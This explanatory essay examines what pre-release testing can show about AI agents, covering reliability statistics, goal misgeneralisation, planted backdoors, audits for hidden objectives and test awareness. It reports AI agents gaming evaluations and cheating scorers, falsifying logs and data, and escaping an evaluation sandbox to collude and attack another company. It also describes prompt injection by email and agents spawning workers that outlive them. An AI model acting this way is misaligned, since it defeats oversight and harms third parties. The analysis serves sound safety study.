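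Give the same model tools and memory and it can act on its answers, although none of its weights have changed. Memory alone adds an enormous number of responses to settle. Suppose one of four offers arrives each day and the model picks one of four actions. If it considers only today's offer, its policy takes 8 bits to specify. If its action can depend on every offer so far, then over ten days there are

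$$4 + 4^2 + \dots + 4^{10} = 1{,}398{,}100$$

possible histories, and the policy takes about 2.8 million bits.

Tools let an agent change what happens next. Foster describes an agent that monitors a company's rented computers, detects a fault and rents more machines in response. Its owners see the cost only after the agent has exceeded its budget. Such an agent may also start other agents that keep running after it stops, so switching it off doesn't always stop everything it started. It also interprets incoming email with the same mechanism it uses for its owner's instructions, so a stranger can sometimes redirect it by emailing it.

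Foster says that in such systems the particular policy doesn't exist until the system runs. But he acknowledges that the model inside is a fixed function, so its responses are already determined, as the purchasing agent's were, though the chooser still can't discover them all.

If the system also learns in use, not even its function stays fixed. Ashby considered this kind of arrangement the most powerful, because it is how genes produce an adult brain that is much better at regulation than anything they could have specified directly. He said the environment supplies much of what the genes do not.

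The environment of a purchasing agent that adjusts its weights after every deal consists largely of suppliers. A supplier who discovers that prompt deliveries train the agent to accept his offers can deliver promptly for a year and then offer it a terrible contract. Some of the bits that determine the agent's answer will have come from him. The manager can go back to the copy she originally tested, but she will lose everything useful the agent has learned since, and the longer she waits, the more she will lose.

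## What testing before release can show

Suppose the manager buys an agent that doesn't learn in use, so the copy she tests is the copy that will sign contracts. Suppose too that it behaves the same way when it is being tested as when it isn't, though some AI systems don't. This is close to the best case for testing an agent, and she can work out fairly exactly how much she learns from the tests.

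### Three thousand clean tests

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent makes a serious mistake on an offer. The manager tests it on $n$ offers drawn at random from the kind it will meet. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances in another, then the agent passes all of them with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

Say she runs 3,000 tests and finds no mistakes. An agent that fails on 1% of offers would almost never manage that, but one that fails on 0.01% would manage it about 74% of the time. The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies

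$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 tests turn up no serious mistakes, the upper bound on the rate of serious mistakes is 0.1%. At that rate, an agent giving 2,000 quotes a day would make about 1,000 serious mistakes in 500 days.

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one series of tests in twenty would come out clean. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this agent's true rate is under 0.1%, because that chance also depends on how good the developer's agents usually are.

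### The best of a hundred

But the manager tested a hundred agents and kept one with a clean record, and some agents get clean records by luck.

Suppose all hundred agents fail on 0.15% of offers, which is above the 0.1% bound. Each has about a 1.1% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, but there is a 67% chance that at least one will. If one does, she would pick it and wrongly conclude that it fails on less than 0.1% of offers.

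To allow for this, she can ask how likely it is that any of $N$ bad agents gets through. That probability is at most $N(1-p)^n$, and setting it to 0.05 gives

$$p \approx \frac{\ln(N/0.05)}{n}$$

For 100 agents and 3,000 tests each, the bound is $7.6/3{,}000$, or about 0.25%. It grows slowly with the number of agents, reaching only about 0.56% for a million. She can also give the winner 3,000 new tests. If it passes those too, the bound returns to 0.1%, as long as she doesn't keep retesting other agents this way until one passes.

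Such testing is practical when the stakes are moderate. In the earlier example, where a failure meant a loss of 1,000, the manager could tolerate roughly one failure in 250. She could pick an agent any way she liked and then give it about 760 new tests. Judging the results at five minutes each would take her 63 hours.

### Software that must almost never fail

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a requirement that an aircraft's control software have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy of software that just met this requirement would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Someone testing 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

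They examine two ways around this. In the first, programmers keep finding and fixing bugs, then extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure.

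Three teams could each write the aircraft's program, with the aircraft following the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different programmers evidently find the same things difficult. A manager who had three agents vote on each contract would face the same problem, and it would probably be worse if the agents came from one developer.

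Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. Purchasing software doesn't clearly qualify. It can go through a year's offers in an afternoon, but somebody also has to decide whether each response was right, and that is slow with contracts. Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that one can scientifically claim only fairly modest reliability for software.

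### Learning more from each test

The rule of three takes into account only whether the agent passed. If the agent's responses vary from run to run, a tester can repeat each test many times and record how often the agent fails. An agent that signs a ruinous contract once in 1,000 tries would probably pass a single trial, but the repeated runs would show that the offer of that contract is riskier than the other offers.

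Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast failures that have not happened yet. They estimate the probability that each of several hundred questions will draw a harmful answer, and look at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of questions grows. If $Q(n)$ is the level that only one question in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

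$$-\ln\bigl(-\ln Q(n)\bigr) \approx a + b \ln n$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. So they can fit a straight line to the riskiest questions in the test and extend it. In forecasts of misuse from 900 questions to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

That is a large improvement on waiting for failures, although a factor of ten matters a lot when the stakes are high. The models were Claude models from 2024. The method assumes that the 90,000 questions come from the same source as the 900, just as the rule of three assumes that later offers resemble the test offers. If either assumption is false, more tests of the old kind won't help.

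### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few of them. The agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else.

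The agent learned to play well. Then the researchers put the coin in random places, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it was using these skills to go right, not to get the coin. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, when an agent acts competently in new situations but towards a goal its trainers didn't intend.

"Get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behaviour when the coin is always at the right-hand end. A million more tests on such levels could have given a tight bound on the failure rate, but that bound would not have applied to levels where the coin is somewhere else.

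At first, the researchers could only guess that the agent had learned to go right, since it might have been heading for the end wall. They tested this by making the wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

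The problem was easy to fix. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could handle coins anywhere in the level. But this fix works only for someone who has realised that the coin's position matters. The manager doesn't know the equivalent in last year's purchasing records, which might be that every supplier who offered a discount was also solvent.

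Sometimes the training doesn't even determine which answer is right. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem. Its training didn't make that choice wrong, because the trainers had never had to specify whether they cared about colour or shape.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general version of this point as a lemma. If the training environment fits more than one goal, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. One possible remedy is to search automatically for situations where the goals lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that favours levels where the agent falls furthest short of the score it could have achieved. Such training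 would favour a level with the coin in the middle, because an agent that runs past the coin gets nothing, but the generator still has to be able to produce that level.

An agent's behaviour in new situations may be regular enough to predict. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek one or two coloured shapes and then offered them pairs of objects in 276 new environments. For each agent, they used some of its choices to score the objects, and these scores correctly predicted which object it would prefer in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents that had learned to seek one object and then another often kept some preference for the first. Brown and Young could also predict preferences fairly well from the order of training alone. The agents were small networks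 in simple mazes, where the researchers knew every feature an agent could prefer.

### Language-model agents on new tasks

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, give reasons to expect that a language-model agent's caution often won't carry over to new tasks as well as its skill does. They trained agents to imitate either a teacher who did tasks safely or one who ignored safety. The agents included a simulated quadcopter and a Llama 3.2 language model that handled customer records. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but on new tasks the agents imitated the safe teacher considerably less well.

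Their explanation is that a small change in the task can require a large change in how to do it safely. If a quadcopter is flying to a point behind a danger zone and the destination moves a metre to the left, the direct route hardly changes, but the best safe route may switch from one side of the zone to the other. Slutzky and colleagues prove that, for a standard class of control problems and under certain conditions, the best controller can change far more sharply with the task when it must also withstand the worst disturbances. So skilful handling of a new type of contract is only weak evidence that the manager's agent will also handle it carefully.

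Further training can also introduce violations. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on workplace tasks with clearly stated limits. In some tasks, the agent could do more real work by exceeding its permitted number of calls to an outside service. The reward measured the work accurately but did not account for the limit. When a quarter of the training tasks had this conflict, the trained agent broke the limit for a higher reward in 97.9% of attempts on one task.

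Some violations appeared on tasks where Shen had seen none before the training. In one comparison, the earlier record was 36 clean attempts, which by the rule of three is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 8%. Even a much longer clean record would have applied only to the model before the training, so a manager who accepts an update from the developer has to start a new count of clean attempts.

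Shen also had more encouraging results. Training with a penalty for any violation raised the rate at which the agent safely finished a set of 32 unfamiliar tasks from 53.1% to 89.1%, even though the penalty had been for a different kind of violation. Slutzky and colleagues say only that safety is harder to carry over, so this doesn't contradict them. But an agent that fails to finish safely about one time in nine would still be a poor choice for signing contracts.

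### Testing on last month's conversations

The most direct way to make tests resemble later use is to draw them from recent use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an existing ChatGPT model, cut each off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. They then counted how often the new model misbehaved in each of 20 ways and compared the counts with what happened after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several GPT-5 models.

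The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were more accurate for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

One forecast was about 21 times too low. The researchers expected about 1.7 cases per 100,000 in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search, but the actual figure was 35.2. Users' conversations hadn't changed enough to explain this. The main cause seems to have been differences between the simulated and real environments, including how replies were generated. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. So a tester can ask exactly the right questions and still get the wrong answer because the surroundings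 differ, as Thompson did when he moved his circuit to another part of the chip.

Forecasts based on older conversations were less accurate, though not useless. Their average error was a factor of 2.44 with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent ones.

The manager could use the same method by replaying last month's quotes. But Williams and colleagues simulated only the next reply, and an agent's actions can change the offers it gets later. A tester also can't let an untried agent use tools that send real orders. For OpenAI's coding agents, the researchers used a second model to imitate the tools' responses. When that model had enough information about the original sessions, another model could hardly tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

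Testing before release is still unlikely to catch rare disasters. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a million simulated ones. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. They also warn against relying on the forecasts when a new model can do things the old one couldn't, because people will use it differently.

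### Why a sorting program can be trusted

Testers observe what an agent does without examining how it works. Someone who understands how it works can sometimes predict what it will do in untested cases.

Flint (2020), in *Search versus design*, imagines needing a program to sort lists of whole numbers, where a single error would kill many people. He could train a neural network to do it, and the conditions are ideal because he knows exactly what a sorted list is and can generate as many examples as he likes. But even if the network passed every test, he would be very uneasy about trusting it with longer lists or larger numbers than those he had tried.

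Or he could write a simple program that takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its proper place among those already sorted. A list of one number is sorted, and if the first $k$ numbers are in order, inserting the next one leaves the first $k+1$ in order. So the program works on a list of any length, including lists longer than anyone will ever test. He still has to check that the code matches this description, but it is only a few lines long.

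Flint thinks this reflects a general difference between design and search. People who design something usually divide it into parts, each with a short, accurate description of what it does. An engineer can use a database without knowing where it stores each bit. A search keeps whatever scores well, whether or not people can understand its parts. To trust the trained sorting network, Flint would try to work out what each piece does until he had, in effect, recovered a program he could check.

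How something was made is an imperfect guide to whether anyone can understand it. Google's scheduling rule came out of a search, but engineers can read it, while many programmers have written code that neither they nor anyone else can follow. NASA's antenna had no understandable parts, but this hardly mattered because the laws governing it were so well known. A chooser can also restrict a search to readable candidates, but this may exclude the ones that perform best.

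### Proofs about particular programs

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that seems to rule out much of this. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, such as whether it always returns a sorted list. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single method can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

As with halting, someone can still prove that a particular program sorts correctly, and a chooser can reject any program she can't judge. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a fixed network that takes a limited number of inputs, each of limited precision, and always stops after the same number of steps. In principle, someone could test such a network on every input, but the obstacle is the amount of computing required.

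For small networks, a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks built for an experimental system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. Each network has five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and 300 internal units with about 13,000 weights. For most of the networks, they proved that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed, the network will never indicate that the way is clear. The proof covers every combination of inputs in those ranges.

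A proof like that gives the chooser some control over an agent's later behaviour, because she can reject any network for which nobody can prove the property. But the proof covers only the network's advice. It doesn't show that the sensors are accurate or that the drone will turn in time. It also depends on describing the danger in terms of five numbers. The manager would need a similarly exact description of a ruinous contract, and her agent may have a million times as many weights as one of those networks.

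### Behaviour that nobody can find

A dishonest developer who trains a model for a client could secretly make it respond differently to specially altered inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the developer can do this so that no one who only tests the model could find even one input that reveals the change in any practical amount of time. For certain simple types of network, even someone who can read all the weights can't tell the altered model from one trained honestly.

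The result relies on the same sort of mathematical difficulty that protects digital signatures. It shows what a skilled and malicious developer could do to some kinds of model, but doesn't imply that ordinary training produces backdoors by accident. The client could still defend against this by training the model herself, or by accepting only models that come with a proof of the property she wants. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues later showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that, for some types of function, one can remove a backdoor without finding it. But the client can't assume that a thorough enough inspection of any finished model would reveal whatever its developer put there.

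### Audits of models with planted secrets

For large language models, neither a proof nor a full understanding is available yet. But researchers can sometimes find particular hidden behaviours, and they have measured how often by planting behaviours for others to look for.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in how scoring systems rate its answers. One supposed flaw was that the systems gave higher ratings to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams who didn't know about the objective then investigated the model. The three teams that could examine the weights and the training data worked it out, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

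That test involved one model and expert investigators. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to routine inspection. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool, which had another model write varied texts for the model being investigated to continue, raised this to 58%.

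Tools for looking inside the models worked less well. They helped somewhat with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had only the weaker training against confessing, raising the success rate from about 40% to 47%. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from examples. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that the investigator sometimes made poor use of good evidence from a tool, so a better investigator might get more out of the same tools. Their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which was far from the strongest model available in 2026.

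Suppose one agent in ten from a developer has a hidden behaviour that the manager would object to, and her auditor detects 58% of these and raises no false alarms. By the formula used earlier for damp houses, the share with a hidden behaviour among the agents that pass is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.42}{0.1 \times 0.42 + 0.9} \approx 0.045$$

The audit cuts her risk from 10% to about 4.5%, which is useful but far from a guarantee. She would probably also get false alarms. Every model in AuditBench had something to find, and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, whereas the manager doesn't know whether her agent is hiding anything.

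Other experiments have had more success examining a model's internals, but with more help. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text, with those expected from a set of reference models. The method found all three planted objectives in each of two models. One objective was to promote a made-up brand of mousse, and the most suspicious features were active on phrases that named it. But the researchers found these features by comparing prompts that brought out the objective with prompts that didn't, and someone who already has such prompts knows roughly where to look.

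Another approach is to train a second model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions in plain English about the first model's activations. The manager could then ask the oracle what her agent takes into account when it prefers one supplier. Oracles were among the better internal tools in AuditBench, but they can express high confidence in wrong answers, according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), oracles that received further training on models with a secret word could develop blind spots for particular concepts. An auditor who relies on an oracle therefore also has to test it on secrets she already knows.

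## Candidates that react to being tested

An antenna radiates the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, so engineers can look for the cause of a wrong measurement in the instruments or the test chamber. A purchasing agent acts on what it observes, which may differ between a test and live use. For example, the prices in the manager's 3,000 test offers may be a year old, or the suppliers may never write back. If the agent's policy treats such offers differently from live ones, the manager will see only how it responds in tests.

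Thompson's circuit also behaved differently away from the bench where he evolved it, but he could discover this by testing it elsewhere. An agent that responds to signs of being tested may detect the same signs in the next test, in which case more testing only adds more misleading results.

### Organisms that stopped copying themselves

A candidate can react to being tested without intending to. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Charles Ofria on digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. Ofria wanted to know how they would evolve to withstand a high mutation rate. They could also evolve to copy themselves faster, which would have confused his results, so he set up a test to remove the faster ones. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied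 itself in an isolated environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they appeared not to copy in the test. Outside it, they copied faster than their ancestors had.

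An organism like this needs no concept of a test. A mutation happened to make some organism halt on particular inputs, so it survived the test while its fast competitors were deleted. Ofria's test itself selected for organisms that it couldn't detect.

He next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the ordinary environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because the organisms now performed the tasks that sped them up only some of the time. One that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards, even though the test no longer looked different. Testing each mutant several times would probably have caught more of them. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

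Volkswagen's engineers produced the same pattern on purpose. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test, in which a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a set pattern of speeds. The software recognized the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The engineers meant to deceive the regulators, but the car was only following a rule with two branches. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads.

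### Recognising a test and acting on it

For the manager's tests to mislead her in this way, her agent has to tell tests from real offers, and it also has to behave differently when it does. Suppose it takes a share $h$ of tests to be tests, and wrongly takes a share $f$ of real offers to be tests. It makes a serious mistake on a share $a$ of the offers it takes for tests and on a share $b$ of the others. Then

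$$\text{mistake rate in use} - \text{mistake rate in tests} = (h - f)(b - a)$$

If the agent can't tell the two apart, $h$ equals $f$ and the gap disappears. It also disappears if the agent recognises every test but behaves the same way regardless, because then $a$ equals $b$.

Suppose the agent recognises 99% of tests but also takes 10% of real offers for tests. It never fails on offers it takes for tests, and it fails on 2% of the rest. It will then fail on 0.02% of the manager's tests, so it has about a 55% chance of passing all 3,000. In use it will fail on 1.8% of offers, or about 36 a day, although passing all 3,000 tests seemed to rule out any failure rate above 0.1%.

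### How well models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one test transcript and one real one, it would assign the higher probability to the test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models did better with transcripts of agents at work than with ordinary chats.

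Needham and colleagues asked the models the question directly, but a model that can answer it may never consider it unprompted. Many current models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they act, and researchers can search that text for remarks about being tested.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that such remarks had become more common in alignment tests during the training of OpenAI's o3 model. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI examined the increase in a March 2026 post. During a stretch of training aimed only at capability, the share of runs in which the model showed awareness of being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This stretch came before any safety training and contained no alignment tests, so the model hadn't simply become familiar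 with them. Such remarks stayed at zero in capability tests.

OpenAI's researchers suspect a more general cause they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen, whether or not the task is a test. Working out what will score well probably helps with many tasks, so training that rewards high scores would tend to favour metagaming. It also increased in capability tests, and in at least one test it increased while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. If the researchers are right, developers may get more metagaming from ordinary training without trying to, much as Ofria did with his organisms.

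Companies publish system cards with their new models, describing how they tested them, and in 2026 these report a good deal of awareness. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalised it significantly more than earlier models. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, the same month, Anthropic called the rates "significant, and not always verbalized". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has figures both from OpenAI's own simulation of coding work and from Apollo's tests:

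| Model | Test | Runs showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | Apollo's tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, very high reasoning effort | Apollo's tests | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | Apollo's tests | 50.6% |

The kind of test evidently matters a lot. Apollo used six environments designed to bring out deception and sabotage, while OpenAI's simulation replayed real tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. Models also make such remarks when nobody is testing them, at a rate of 0.76% in the original coding sessions, which came from several models.

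These percentages count only what models write, and a model could recognise a test without writing anything about it. In one of the o3 tests, the model was under strong pressure to falsify a log. Between the end of capability training and release, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The released model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about grading. OpenAI said it was still working on ways to tell which.

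### What models do when they notice

Whether an agent knows it is being tested matters to the manager only if it changes what the agent does, and there is some evidence that it can. In a 2025 study, Apollo and OpenAI altered models' reasoning and found that the models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested than when they were not.

In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers instead suppressed the internal activity that represents being tested and looked for changes in behaviour. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes their finding that some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly going along with harmful instructions and misuse, with limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic thought the model might therefore assist with misuse somewhat more in real use than in tests. But it also suggested that considering whether a request is a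 test may be part of how the model detects suspicious requests. In that case, the model would do the same in real use, and the test results would be about right.

A model that thinks about the grader does not always behave better. In many of the o3 tests, misbehaviour rose or stayed similarly high while metagaming increased. OpenAI points out that a model can recognise an alignment test and still guess wrongly what the test rewards, for instance by deciding to follow every instruction, including the dangerous ones.

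A test can even make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and in 60 of 499 runs Astra attacked simulated targets outside the challenge. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. The Institute was still investigating, and noted that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond what they were allowed to do.

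OpenAI therefore counts verbalised metagaming, which is any reasoning about grading or monitoring, separately from *oversight gaming*, where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was supposed to measure. OpenAI uses another model to classify the cases from the chain of thought, and acknowledges that this can't establish what caused the behaviour.

### A score that could mean three things

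A candidate can also spoil a test by interfering with the scoring. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary program called GenProg, which repairs faulty software by making random changes and keeping the versions that score best. In one experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which was stored in a set of files. After several generations, many programs that were still broken got perfect scores at once. One of them had deleted the files, and with nothing to compare against, the scoring function gave full marks to it and all the others.

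METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had a subtler version of this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids.

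METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, far outside the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, but it also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours.

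The scoring rule can greatly change a model's measured horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if those tasks are left out. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's horizon if cheating counts as failure, but within it under the other two rules.

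None of these rules gives the tester the measurement they wanted. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have done those tasks honestly, and counting it as success assumes it could have. Leaving the tasks out assumes they resemble the rest, but a model may cheat mostly on the tasks it finds hardest. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

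The manager would be in the same position if her best agent had reached its savings target partly by recording unpaid invoices as paid. She would have learned something important about the agent, but not how much money it could save honestly.

### A test that reached another company

A test chamber absorbs whatever an antenna transmits during a measurement. But to see what an agent does with a tool, testers have to let it use the tool, or something that works like it. The test is therefore already a small delegation, and the agent may do harm before anyone has decided whether to deploy it.

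In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and relied on isolating the agents from the internet and from one another. But according to OpenAI's August technical report, agents reached the public internet from 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did much of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

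Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the evaluation, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and reject any answer reached by the wrong route. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not built that check into the scorer, so the agents were apparently reacting to a feature of the test that they had inferred but that didn't exist.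 Some of them also falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

OpenAI had received warnings. On 27 June an automated alert led its staff to unexpected activity in an earlier run of the same evaluation, and the people on call advised that they didn't need to stop it. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and made repairs, and the evaluations resumed two days later. It noticed suspicious activity again on 19 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on several signs.

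Being able to reject every candidate protects someone choosing among finished designs, because a bad antenna can be thrown away with no further consequences. OpenAI could also reject its research model, and had never planned to release it, but that did not protect Hugging Face.

We can't infer from the incident how often a released model would do something similar. The models lacked the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and OpenAI says those safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. The outside investigators spent only six days on site, had to hand much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

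However, an agent tested with real tools and live connections can do real damage. Simulating everything, as the AI Security Institute did, is safer, but the agent may notice the simulation.

### What tests still catch

An agent has to recognise nearly every test to pass a long series of them without a failure. If the agent that makes mistakes on 2% of the offers it doesn't think are tests could recognise only 80% of the manager's tests instead of 99%, it would fail 0.4% of them, or about 12 in 3,000, and would have almost no chance of a clean record.

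Models also fail tests they have some reason to suspect. After the July incident, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a forbidden shortcut near each one. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, even though its reasoning sometimes discussed how the trap was built. Bad results can also limit a model's use. Since the incident, OpenAI has required its Astra models to go through alignment tests before its staff can use them widely as coding agents.

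GPT-6 Astra never attacked the planted shortcut, but this result is harder to interpret because OpenAI also found a lot of metagaming in the test, mostly about whether the task was impossible on purpose. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo thought low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra often showed awareness of being tested and the testing was brief.

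More realistic tests are harder to recognise. OpenAI's coding simulation used much the same method as Williams and colleagues, with 54,218 past tasks. A judge shown the simulated and original versions of the same session mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had shown awareness of a test, the reduction was about 57%. Awareness that the models expressed therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though awareness that didn't appear in their reasoning still could.

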